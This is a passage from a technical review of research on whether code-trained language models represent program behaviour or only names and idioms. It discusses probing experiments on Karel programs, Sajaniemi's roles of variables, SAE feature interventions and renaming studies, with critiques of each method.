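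The altered rules also have to be a fair comparison. A follow-up by Jin and Rinard, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), sets out when they are. Write acc(A, B) for the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on rules B when the language model was trained on rules A. To measure what the model learned from the original rules M, one would ideally compute acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M), but this means training a second language model on the altered rules M′. The cheaper comparison, acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), is a safe substitute if two conditions hold:

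acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M).

The altered rules must be no harder to probe for than the original ones, whether or not they match the model's training.

The flipped rules should nearly meet both conditions, because a flipped world is a mirror image of the original. The adversarial rules may not, because four of the five operations turn the robot, compared with two under the original rules, so its direction changes more often and is probably harder to track. This may explain some of the adversarial gap. A better control would permute the five meanings, so that `turnRight` might place a marker and `putMarker` might move the robot. On random programs, the permuted language would be just as hard as the original without being its mirror image.

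Another problem is that each prompt contains five output grids, all computed under the original rules. A model that merely carried this information forward would reveal where the robot ends up, which would help a probe for the original rules much more than a probe for altered rules. Jin and Rinard ran a version that replaced the outputs with empty grids and fed the model the reference programs. Scores were highest for the state one step back, where the gap between original and flipped rules shrank to just 0.7 points for the linear probe, 0.3 with one hidden layer and 0.1 with two. The gaps between original and adversarial rules remained, at 9.1, 15.1 and 4.8 points.

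The model had never seen empty outputs in training, so its activations may have been less orderly than usual, and Jin and Rinard stress that the flipped rules are a very demanding comparison. Even so, the fairest comparison gives the smallest gaps, and the large gaps come from rules that may themselves be harder. The experiment makes it less likely that the activations record only syntax, but doesn't rule it out. The evidence comes mostly from the weaker probes, which have less capacity to execute programs.

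Jin and Rinard also report that the activations predict states the program has yet to reach, but the evidence for this is thinner. A baseline that uses the robot's true current state as its prediction scores 83.9% one step ahead and 75.6% two steps ahead. The two-layer probe scores 79.2% and 77.3%, so it beats the baseline only at two steps, and by less than two percentage points.

### Recall and copying

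The model could also have recalled states that it saw as outputs during training. Every training program has at least six operations, whereas the test includes programs of one to five, so Jin and Rinard argue that the model can't have retrieved the first five states of any run. Probes predicted these early states well. With two hidden layers, their accuracy on direction was 87.1% at the fifth state and 87.6% at the sixth, where retrieval first becomes possible. Their accuracy on position fell gradually from 93.3% after one operation to 73.6% after six, as one would expect if errors build up during execution.

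The results showed some signs of retrieval. The linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% at the fifth state to 59.9% at the sixth, and Jin and Rinard accept that recall and inference probably coexist. Their argument is also slightly too strong, because a long program can have the same effect as a short one. For example, adding two pairs of cancelling turns to `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft` gives a seven-operation program with the same result, and random corpora contain such programs. But the grids are random too, so a model would still need to generalise from one grid to another to benefit from having seen them.

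An earlier workshop version, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, also reports that the model's correct programs were shorter on average than the training programs. Random programs contain many unnecessary steps, so a shorter equivalent often exists. The shorter outputs may be evidence that the model produces programs for their result instead of imitating the corpus, but they could also come from the decoding method. Jin and Rinard had the model pick the most probable token at each step, which could favour short programs even if it had learned the training distribution perfectly. If all lengths and all five operations are equally common, any particular six-operation program is 5⁴ = 625 times as likely to appear in the corpus as any particular ten-operation program. The model would still have to identify which short programs are correct, which is the more interesting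 ability.

### Whether text alone can teach meaning

The experiment was partly a response to *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which argues that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. The meaning of a Java program, for example, is the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They consider this test absurdly unfair because nothing in the training data shows what execution does.

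Colleagues objected that real code includes unit tests, which check that a piece of code gives the expected result. Bender and Koller agreed that these tests could supply some meaning, but only to a learner built to identify and interpret them.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalises this dispute. Its learner can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is an idealised version of reading `assert` statements. The paper proves that these checks are enough to represent meaning if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property called strong transparency. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one with the same value as the expression, and uses that string's position as the expression's meaning. Two expressions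 then get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

Variables break this property, since `x` can be 2 in one program and 3 in another, and Merrill and colleagues constructed a case where no learner can succeed. Suppose a function returns `n < M`, where M is a fixed number that is unknown to the learner and may be infinite. The learner can choose any n and test whether the function returns `True`. If every test returns `True` and the largest n tested was 1,000, M could be 1,001 or infinite, and the function's output at n = 1,001 depends on which it is. Testing more values leaves the same ambiguity above the largest n tested.

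The proof requires correct answers for every n, however large. Merrill and colleagues note that the learner could find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range if n had an upper limit. So the theorem limits what any learner can do in the worst case, but it is weak evidence about how well a model can learn ordinary programs.

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained small models from scratch on pairs of logical formulas with the same truth value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). A probe on the activations of a next-token model could tell whether two new formulas were equivalent with 98.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 79.9% in a minimally changed language where an expression's value could depend on its context. For models with random weights, probe accuracy stayed at 50%.

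When Wu and colleagues left trivial statements of the form a = a out of the training corpus, the same probe's accuracy dropped to chance. The probe also stayed at chance on a model trained to fill in hidden tokens, yet that model was 95.4% accurate when they directly tested its predictions of a formula's value, so a failed probe doesn't show that a model has learned nothing.

The Karel corpus contains 2.5 million pairs of input and output grids, the kind of information that Bender and Koller's Java example withholds, so the success of Jin and Rinard's model doesn't refute that example. It does count against Bender and Koller's reply about unit tests, because Jin and Rinard didn't equip the model to recognise input-output examples, and next-token prediction was enough for it to write correct programs. The experiment also avoids the difficulty that Merrill and colleagues identified, since these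 Karel programs have no variables.

The examples also explain how a model could learn states it never saw, though a single example isn't enough. *Latent Causal Probing* describes a robot that places a marker and then turns right. The final grid would look the same if "place a marker" meant "jump to a random square" and "turn right" meant "go back, place a marker and turn right". Other programs would contradict these rules, so a large and varied corpus can leave the ordinary rules as the only reasonable explanation.

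The Karel experiment therefore rules out human coding conventions as an explanation, but the result may still depend on the data. If the model represents the robot's state, it learned to do so because the corpus pairs every program with its results. The experiment supports the weaker claim in a very small language, to the extent that the altered-rule controls hold up. It doesn't support the stronger claim, because people chose the probes' labels here too.

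### Loops, branches and visible states

Real programs have loops and branches, but nobody appears to have repeated the Karel experiment on such programs while keeping the intermediate states hidden. The best-known models that follow execution through loops and branches learned from examples that show those states. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model trained on execution records from more than 120 million Python functions. In these records, each executed statement comes with a snapshot of the program's variables, and the model learns to predict the next statement and snapshot (*Debugging code world models*, 2026).

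Code World Model is good evidence that a language model can learn to simulate Python, but the snapshots of program state in its training data could account for any program states that a probe found in it. A closer successor to the Karel experiment would add loops, variables and conditionals to a synthetic language one at a time, and show the model each program's inputs and outputs but not its intermediate states.

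### Twin models for real code

To run the matching test on human-written code, researchers would train two models on different versions of the same corpus, with the same architecture, training settings and amount of data. One version would keep the code as people wrote it. In the other, a program would consistently replace names with meaningless ones, choose at random between equivalent idioms, and remove comments. Automated tests would check that the code's behaviour hadn't changed. Researchers would then probe both models for the same properties, such as variable roles, on new programs in both styles.

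If both twins represent a role equally well, they did not need the conventions that were rewritten to learn it. If only the twin trained on the original programs represents the role, learning it depended on those conventions. The main advantage of training twins is that it can reveal this dependence, which testing a finished model on edited programs can miss because the model might learn a role with the help of names and later recognise it without them.

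Rewriting changes how predictable the code is and how many tokens it takes up, so the twins can't match in every respect. The rewriter can also introduce its own conventions, such as numbering variables in order of appearance. Two models trained on the same corpus with different random starts will differ somewhat, so a fair comparison needs several models of each kind. Rewriting also can't remove the influence of people's choices about which programs to write.

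The nearest existing work is on pretraining with obfuscated code, in which uninformative names replace the original ones. In *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models at four sizes, from 255 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on about 272 billion tokens each. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary text and code. For the other, they replaced some of the ordinary code with 88 billion tokens of obfuscated code and of translations between obfuscated and original versions. The obfuscation changed names to labels such as `VAR_3` and `FUNC_0`.

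The models trained partly on obfuscated code did better throughout. In one test, models complete programs after edits that change the code's form but keep its meaning. On the edits to syntax, the largest ordinary model solved 26.2% of the problems and its obfuscation-trained counterpart solved 36.0%. On ordinary code completion in five languages, they scored 16.7% and 23.6%. Paul and colleagues also took an ordinary model that had finished training and trained it on 8 billion tokens of the translation data, which barely helped on the edited programs (26.9%). The data may help less when it is added after the main training, or 8 billion tokens may be too few.

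These results suggest that names can act as a shortcut during training, and that a model learns more about the rest of the code when names are less reliable. But comparing the two models in each pair doesn't isolate this effect. The obfuscation-trained model still saw 64 billion tokens of ordinary code, and the translation pairs explicitly taught it which names people would choose. The obfuscator left idioms unchanged, and in about a quarter of samples it also replaced the names of imported libraries, which can change what a program does. Paul and colleagues measured only performance, so it is not known whether the models' internal representations differ.

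Smaller experiments come closer to the design in one respect, because they remove the original names from the training set. *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec* (2020) trained code2vec, an older network that turns code into vectors, on code with meaningful variable names and on code with random ones. The version trained on random names predicted method names about equally well whether or not variable names were visible. On obfuscated code, it did better than the version trained on meaningful names.

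In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), Shen and colleagues fine-tuned existing code models to summarise programs. On code with misleading names, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B scored 12.31 after fine-tuning on the original code and 15.95 after fine-tuning on code with anonymous names. On normally named code, it scored 22.22 after the first kind of fine-tuning and 20.73 after the second. Neither kind removed the gap between scores on normal and altered names. Fine-tuning also comes too late for a twin test, since the model had already learned human naming habits in pretraining.

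## Variable roles in human-written code

Training twin models is expensive, so researchers mostly test finished models on human-written code. To separate behaviour from names and idioms in that code, they can give the same prediction task to a probe and to a simple classifier that sees only the program text. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence that the model tracks behaviour. Researchers can then edit the program so that a variable behaves differently while nearly everything else stays the same, and check whether the probe's score drops. Vasson and colleagues ran both tests on variable roles.

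### Sajaniemi's eleven roles

Jorma Sajaniemi, a Finnish computer scientist, defined these roles to help beginners understand programs. For *Visualizing Roles of Variables to Novice Programmers* (Sajaniemi, 2002), he sorted the 528 variables in 109 programs from three Pascal textbooks into nine roles and a small "other" group. A variable's role depends on the sequence of values it takes and on how those values relate to other variables, not on what the program uses the variable for. One of his examples applies the test `> 0` to two variables with different roles. The first test checks the number the user has just typed, and the second detects the end of a countdown.

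The current set has eleven roles. Sajaniemi and Kuittinen's teaching page *Roles of Variables* (2013) illustrates each with a short program and estimates that fixed values, steppers and most-recent holders make up about 70% of variables in simple programs.

| Role | How the variable behaves | Typical code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Keeps its initial value | `limit = 4` |
| Stepper | Moves through a predictable series | `i += 1` |
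| Most-recent holder | Holds the latest value received | `line = read()` |
| Most-wanted holder | Holds the best value so far | `if x > best: best = x` |
| Gatherer | Combines the values seen so far | `total += x` |
| Follower | Takes another variable's old value | `prev = node` |
| One-way flag | Changes once and never changes back | `if x < 0: seen = True` |
| Temporary | Holds a value very briefly | `tmp = a[0]`, during a swap |
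| Organizer | Only rearranges its elements | `names.sort()` |
| Container | Gains and loses elements | `queue.append(x)` |
| Walker | Moves through a data structure | `node = node.next` |

Programmers seem to recognise these groups without learning the names. Sajaniemi and Navarro Prieto (2005), in *Roles of Variables in Experts' Programming Knowledge*, asked 13 professionals to read five short C programs and sort 30 variables by similarity. The programs were designed to mix operators, loops and naming styles within each role. On a similarity scale where identical groupings score 1, the programmers' groups scored 0.51 against the roles, 0.19 against a grouping by form of assignment, and 0.11 against a grouping by naming style. The analysis left out one programmer who had sorted by naming style, but including him would have raised the naming-style score to about 0.18 at most.

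### Labelling the variables

Vasson and colleagues needed far more labelled variables than people could label by hand, so they wrote rules for recognising each role in graphs produced by Joern. This tool turns source code into a graph of its syntax, control flow and data dependencies without running the program. The main rule for a most-wanted holder matches a comparison that determines whether a new candidate replaces the current value, then checks that the variable's other assignments fit.

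It processed 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, only 53 of them in Ruby. About 1.74 million of the 3.5 million variables received at least one role. Fixed values account for three quarters of the labels, while the corpus has just 1,499 most-wanted holders and 724 followers.

A person then labelled 660 variables without seeing the tool's answers. Of the roles the tool assigned, 85.5% matched the person's labels, but it found only 67.8% of the roles the person identified. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was very high for most-wanted holders (0.95) and low for most-recent holders (0.55). The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so these figures don't describe the corpus as a whole. The missed roles still matter because the experiments use variables without a given label as negative examples.

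### Probes and text classifiers

The main test has 4,238 pairs, none of them in Ruby. Each pair matches a variable that has a certain role with one that doesn't, from the same language and with a similar name length, number of loops and so on. After the relevant statement, the researchers inserted another mention of the variable, such as `print(best)`, and read the activations there. They tested five models, each with a set of publicly available SAEs: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B.

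They scored each method by average precision. Each method ranks all the variables by how strongly they appear to have the role. For each variable that has the role, they calculated the share of variables up to that point in the ranking that have it, then averaged these shares. If the only two variables with the role rank first and third in a list of four, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. A method that gave all four variables the same score would get 0.50.

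Probes averaged 0.90 and the best single SAE features 0.72. Much of this gap comes from using only one feature, since probes that combined 64 features did nearly as well as probes on the full activations. The information was also easier to read from activations than to get by asking a model directly. Gemma 3 27B, the best of twelve models questioned, answered 72.1% of a similar set of yes-or-no questions correctly (guessing gives 50%) when given the role's definition and eight worked examples.

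One text classifier counts short runs of characters in the variable's name, and a second counts them in all the code up to the point where the probe reads. Neither has any information about the order of distant pieces of code. The second classifier still reached 0.90 for most-wanted holders, compared with 0.95 for the probe and 0.75 for the best single feature. So for the role that looks most like evidence of abstract understanding, short character sequences can account for all but 0.05 of the probe's 0.45 gain over the 0.50 baseline.

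The probes' advantage over the code classifier was larger for other roles. Averaged over all eleven roles in a smaller set of pairs, the code classifier ranked a variable with the role above one without it 74% of the time, while the probes did so nearly 90% of the time. The probes also beat both text classifiers for every role in every model.

But this is weaker evidence for behaviour than it seems. The text classifiers were trained on 5,321 pairs, whereas the language models were trained on vast amounts of code and must have learned many more idioms. A probe could beat a weak text classifier simply because the model has learned more ways of writing a running maximum. Vasson and colleagues don't report a comparison with a text classifier trained on far more examples or with an untrained model of the same architecture, either of which would be fairer.

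Researchers can also try to subtract a surface cue from the activations. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a small Qwen model would solve a programming task before the model wrote any code. The probe's AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every activation dimension, the probe still scored 0.842. This rules out length as the main explanation, but the words of a prompt can also reveal how hard a task is, and the study has no baseline that predicts success from those words.

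### Edits that remove the role

For a stricter test, Vasson and colleagues changed how a variable behaves and left most of the program alone. In one example, a loop adds up running times with `total += result`. Changing this line to `total = result` turns `total` from a gatherer into a most-recent holder. Language models reviewed the edits to check that the original variable had the role and the edited one didn't, but nobody ran the programs to confirm this. The review left 1,698 pairs.

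The probes gave the original a higher score than its edited version in 81–88% of pairs, depending on the model. The code classifier scored 75%, and the name classifier scored exactly 50% because the names hadn't changed.

Yet at thresholds chosen earlier on ordinary code, the probes classified 68–71% of the edited variables as still having the role. The reported averages imply that they accepted over 90% of the originals. This is compatible with the ranking results because ranking only compares two scores. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, a probe that gives the original 0.9 and the edited version 0.7 ranks them correctly but accepts both. The update that defines the role clearly affects the score, but the surrounding code often seems enough to keep the score above the threshold.

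Another possible explanation for the ranking result is that the probe's score falls because the edited code is odd, whatever the variable does. People wrote the originals, while the edits often look like bugs, such as a loop that overwrites a total and then divides it by the number of runs. Vasson and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary code, so the probes weren't trained to spot edits. But the test can't rule out this explanation because it has no equally odd edits that preserve the variable's role.

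A study of bugs shows why this distinction matters. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) found a direction in activations that helps to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), looked for this direction using pairs of programs that differed only in one inserted bug. The resulting direction was 83.3% accurate on new pairs of the same kind from BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks. But when used to pick the correct program from four independent attempts at a task, it succeeded only 19.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A direction fitted to ordinary correct and incorrect programs succeeded 56.7% of the time on the same test.

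Part of this failure came from reading the wrong layer. Choosing the layer using the real task raised the 19.6% to 32.9%. On HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, the two kinds of direction were much closer (47.6% and 52.8%). Rewriting the buggy programs without changing their behaviour made little difference on either set. Sensitivity to a small edit therefore differs from recognising a property across independently written programs, and a claim about roles needs evidence of both.

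Single SAE features did much worse on the role-changing edits. The Gemma 3 4B feature for extreme values, which also responded to a sentence about the lowest fares, had an AUROC of 0.848 for most-wanted holders in ordinary pairs. With edited programs as the negatives, its AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. A feature that responds to words and patterns associated with extremes would produce similar results.

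Names explain little of the probes' success. In 100 pairs per role, the researchers gave the variable in question a neutral name and left the other names and comments unchanged. The probes' AUROC fell by only 0.6–1.7 percentage points, to 0.878–0.887, while the name classifier's fell from 0.602 to 0.492, as expected. The probes' yes-or-no decisions were less stable, changing for 10.8% of variables with the role and 12.4% of those without it.

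### Where to read the activations

These language models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and those before it. In `total = total + x`, the first `total` comes before the expression that makes it a gatherer. Editing only that expression therefore can't change the activations at the first `total`, however well the model represents the program.

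Vasson and colleagues trained separate probes at three positions, using one layer from each model. At the variable's original position, the probes ranked the original above the edited version in 49.5–59.4% of pairs, close to chance. They did so in 79.0–91.5% of pairs at the end of the statement and 85.6–92.0% at the inserted mention. The end-of-statement results are reassuring because the researchers hadn't added anything to the program there. Researchers who probed only the original position could easily have concluded that the models ignore behaviour.

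The best position also varies by task. In the 2026 study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that averaging activations over the whole program worked better on BigCodeBench, where one method scored 71–77%, compared with 48–54% at the last token. On HumanEval, the last token worked better. A negative result from a single position is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

### Removing and adding roles

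A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Vasson and colleagues also intervened while three Gemma models wrote short Python programs. To remove a feature with direction d (scaled to length 1), they changed each weight matrix W that writes into the model's running activations:

W′ = W − (Wdᵀ)d.

This deletes the part of each matrix's output that points along d. They then checked whether the role had disappeared from the generated program and whether the program passed its three tests. Each outcome below is for one feature on one task.

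| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 of 91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 of 109 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 of 187 |

The features may still be related to roles despite the low figures in the last column. A program that needs a running total should fail without one, unless the model writes a different solution, such as calling `sum`. Both models also solved few tasks without any intervention. Gemma 2 2B solved 33 of the 121, and Gemma 3 4B solved 14.

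The comparison with random features is more informative. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the selected feature for most-wanted holders eliminated the role every time, but so did removing at least one of ten random SAE features from the same layer. Removing the selected gatherer feature had a larger effect than removing any of its random controls. Removing either selected feature also lowered the share of solved tasks by about 30 percentage points, so the roles may have disappeared because the programs were broken. Overall, role changes in programs that passed their tests were 1.3–3.7 percentage points more common with the selected features than with random ones, and all three confidence intervals included zero.

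Adding features did no better. In Gemma 2 2B, adding them produced the missing role in only 10–19% of eligible cases. Across the three models, the advantage over random features was 0.9–1.9 points, again with intervals that included zero. In a separate experiment, the researchers chose the steering strength under a rule that limited the loss of correct programs, and the best strength was zero in ten of eleven combinations of model and role.

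Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, report a more positive result for correctness, using SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. One feature predicted failed programs with an F1 score of 0.821, which they describe as reliable enough for an error alarm. But the model failed about 70% of the tasks, so an alarm that went off every time would score about the same (precision 0.70, recall 1, F1 about 0.82). The feature's AUROC of about 0.6 is a better measure, and it shows that the feature only weakly distinguishes failed programs from correct ones.

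Steering with another feature fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the model's 29.9% success rate, this would fix roughly 2.8 programs in every 100 and break 4.4. Removing the feature broke 83.6% of correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The difference is large, but there was only one control, from a much earlier layer. The steering feature also promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks, and without it the model often wrote only comments or nothing. The feature may be necessary for producing code in the usual format, which a correct answer needs but which doesn't make an answer correct.

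### Textbook roles and learned idioms

Sajaniemi defines roles by how variables behave, but his categories come from the programs that people write. According to *Changes in the Role Set* on the Roles of Variables Home Page, the set grew from nine roles to ten, and then to eleven after surveys of other styles of programming. The last revision added containers and walkers and dropped "transformation". The categories also depend on the programming language. The distinction between organizers and containers is needless in Python, according to a 2007 abstract on the same site.

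Some roles also depend on the reader. Sajaniemi and Navarro Prieto give the example of a variable that runs through the Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two. A mathematician who knows the series may see a stepper, while a beginner may see a gatherer. Roles are labels that people choose, so they can't be used to test the stronger claim. They could be used to test the weaker one if the examples separated a variable's behaviour from the usual ways of writing it.

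The current examples don't do this well, because the labelling rules are largely a list of idioms. To count as a most-wanted holder, a variable usually needs a comparison followed by an assignment, or a call to `min` or `max`. A variable that keeps the largest value in some other way doesn't get the label, so the test never includes it as a positive example. The human study has a similar gap. It varied the loops and the assigned expressions, but all five of its most-wanted holders changed inside an `if` statement.

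The probes recognised 99.4% of most-wanted holders written with a comparison and 96.6% of those written with `min` or `max`. But the model could have learned these two common idioms separately, and probes that also accept about 70% of edited programs can easily achieve high recall. Single features for steppers depended more on how the code was written. They detected 89.5% of steppers in `for` loops but only 62.4% of the others. Differences between programming languages explain part of this gap, but within Python, recall still fell from 90.4% to 75.0%, in a small sample.

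### The same role in a rare form

A better test would keep the role but use an implementation that people rarely write. It would also need an equally strange program with a different role, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by noticing unusual code. Suppose that `v` starts at 0 and a loop goes through a list of non-negative whole numbers, calling each one `x`:

| | Keeps the largest value | Adds the values up |
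|---|---|---|
| Common form | `if x > v: v = x` | `v = v + x` |
| Rare form | `v = (v + x + abs(v - x)) // 2` | `v = (v + x + abs(v + x)) // 2` |

The rare forms work because `abs` removes a minus sign. The sum of two numbers plus the distance between them is twice the larger number, so halving it gives the maximum. Changing the inner minus to a plus gives twice the sum before halving. On the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the code in the left column produces 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and the code in the right column produces 3, 4, 8, 9, 14. The rare most-wanted holder and the rare gatherer differ by one character and use the same variable name.

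Let s be the score from a probe for most-wanted holders, trained only on common forms. The useful quantities are the differences within each row:

D_common = s(common maximum) − s(common sum)

D_rare = s(rare maximum) − s(rare sum).

If the probe detects behaviour, D_rare should be clearly positive and not much smaller than D_common. If it detects idioms, D_common should be large and D_rare close to zero. A general drop in score for strange code would affect both rare programs about equally and cancel out. We should run the same test on the text classifier, because a single character can still reveal the answer if it appears in the training examples.

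This one formula for the maximum is not enough, especially since it is a familiar programming puzzle. Researchers would need many pairs built in different ways. For example, `[v, x][x > v]` also selects the larger value, while `[v, x][x > 0]` selects the latest positive one, which makes `v` a most-recent holder. Researchers would also have to count how often each form occurs in a public training corpus instead of guessing that it is rare, and they should label the variables by running the programs on many lists. Vasson and colleagues' rules would miss the rare form of the maximum, and might even label its variable a gatherer because the expression combines the old value with new data.

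If the probe fails on the rare forms, the reason might be that the model can't work out what the formula does, so researchers should first ask it for the final value of `v` on a few short lists. If the model can answer, it may represent the role differently in unfamiliar code. Training the probe on some rare forms and testing it on others would help to check this. If the probe still couldn't tell the rare maximum from the rare sum, its high scores on ordinary code would probably come from familiar idioms.

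## Changing names while behaviour stays the same

Names are the clearest human convention in code. Researchers can replace a name with a neutral or misleading one without changing what the program does, then check whether a model's answer follows the name or the code. In the experiments on variable roles, neutral names barely lowered the probes' scores. Models' answers depend much more on names, so it matters whether a model that follows a misleading name also has correct information about what the code does.

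### Which names can safely change

Safe renaming has to be consistent. Every occurrence of a variable gets the same new name, and two different variables never end up sharing one. Even swapping `best` and `x` in the earlier loop is harmless:

```
x = nums[0]
for best in nums:
    if best > x:
        x = best
```

This still finds the largest value, which is now in `x`. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) distinguishes this kind of renaming from scrambling, which draws a new name separately for each occurrence. Scrambling could turn `if best > x` into `if best > best`. A model may therefore do worse on scrambled code only because the program is broken.

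Local variables are usually safe to rename, but names defined in outside code are not. For example, `nums.sort()` stops working if `sort` is renamed. Renaming a parameter can also break a program, because another part of it might pass the parameter by name, as in `search(limit=4)`. For this reason, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, did not rename parameters. The new name can cause problems too, since a variable called `max` would block later calls to Python's built-in `max`.

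Early results differed on how much renaming variables affects code models. Ahmed and colleagues hid comparison operators in Java code and had GraphCodeBERT, a small early model, fill them in, both in the original code and in an equivalent version with the branches swapped. The model got both versions right in 65.19% of cases with the original names and 64.64% after the local variables were renamed. Hooda and colleagues had ten larger models complete Python functions. Using random or shuffled variable names changed whether the completed function passed its tests in about 12–29% of cases, with smaller effects in larger models.

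The tasks may explain much of the difference. The code after a missing operator often determines the operator, while the end of a function is more open, and names help a model guess it. Hooda and colleagues' measure also counts both improvements and failures, so it shows how unstable the completions are, not how much worse they get.

### Missing names and false names

The most systematic test is Shen and colleagues' Face/Off framework, which shows models the same code under different names. *Similar* names are close in meaning to the originals. *Anonymous* names are placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`. *Confusing* names come from an unrelated function, matched by type of identifier and order of appearance. After each renaming, the researchers check that only the names in the program's syntax tree have changed.

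They used four tasks. In matching, a model decides whether a description fits a piece of code, and half of the descriptions do. In search, it ranks pieces of code for each description, and the score is the average of 1/rank for the correct piece. In summarisation, it describes the code in one sentence, and the researchers score that sentence by the words it shares with a human description. In completion, it finishes a partly written function, and tests check whether the result works. The first three tasks use 600 samples of public code.

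| Task and model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, GPT-4o-mini (% correct) | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Search, Text-embedding-3 (average 1/rank, × 100) | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Summarisation, GPT-4o-mini (word overlap) | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completion, GPT-4o-mini (% passing tests) | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Every model scored lowest on every task when the names were confusing. The models are from 2023 and 2024, except for three small ones that are older.

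Some of these drops have little to do with behaviour. The summary score is higher when a summary shares words with the human description, and human descriptions often share words with the names in the code. Shen and colleagues also shuffled all the tokens of the original programs at random, which destroys the programs but keeps their vocabulary. GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of the shuffled tokens scored 15.04, about the same as its summaries of intact programs with anonymous names (14.97). The score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has identified what the code does.

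Completion is better in this respect because the tests run the code. Anonymous names changed scores little, from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 3, whereas confusing names lowered the four models' scores by 11–29 points. But an unfinished function doesn't yet have a fixed behaviour. In one example, the original function calculates the mean absolute deviation, and the part shown to the model calculates an average. When the names came from a function called `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo continued the code by counting even and odd numbers. This doesn't fit well with calculating an average, but the model had no description of the task, so the function's name was its best evidence of what the programmer wanted.

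Shen and colleagues' follow-up to the matching task avoids this problem. The model is given a finished function with confusing names and chooses between two descriptions. One describes what the code does, and the other describes the function from which the names were taken. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Original | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
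| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Removing the names had almost no effect on three of the four models, so they could choose the right description from the rest of the code. But false names led the same models to choose the wrong description about a quarter of the time. False names also affected the summaries, which became more similar to descriptions of the function that supplied the names than to random descriptions, though they stayed closer to descriptions of the real code.

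The conflict between the names and the code seems to matter more than the strangeness of the names. Placeholders such as `var0` are at least as strange as ordinary words borrowed from another function, yet they did much less harm. This partly answers the objection that renamed code is unusual input. Warning the models that names might be false, or asking them to replace every name with a placeholder before answering, narrowed the gap between summaries of code with original names and summaries of code with confusing names, but didn't close it.

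### When the code settles the answer

Names should matter less when the surrounding code makes the answer clear. To check this, Shen and colleagues selected 317 Python variables whose types follow from nearby code, such as a literal value or an operation. In each case, they renamed only that variable, either to a placeholder or to a name usually given to a different type, and asked for its type.

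| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Conflicting name | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

No change from the original was statistically significant, so models don't simply follow names and disregard the other evidence. However, the control makes it easy to ignore the name. In `count = 0`, a single token shows the type, so a model can get it right without working out what the program does. All the other names in the file also stayed the same.

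Predicting a program's output is a harder test, because a model usually has to follow several steps. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, used 96 fairly complex programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, and 37 from ClassEval, a set of longer Python classes. They replaced names with placeholders, with strings of characters that look alike, with terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, or with names that suggest the wrong behaviour. The prompts asked the models to work through the programs step by step. These are the percentages of correct answers on LiveCodeBench:

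| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Unrelated terms | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

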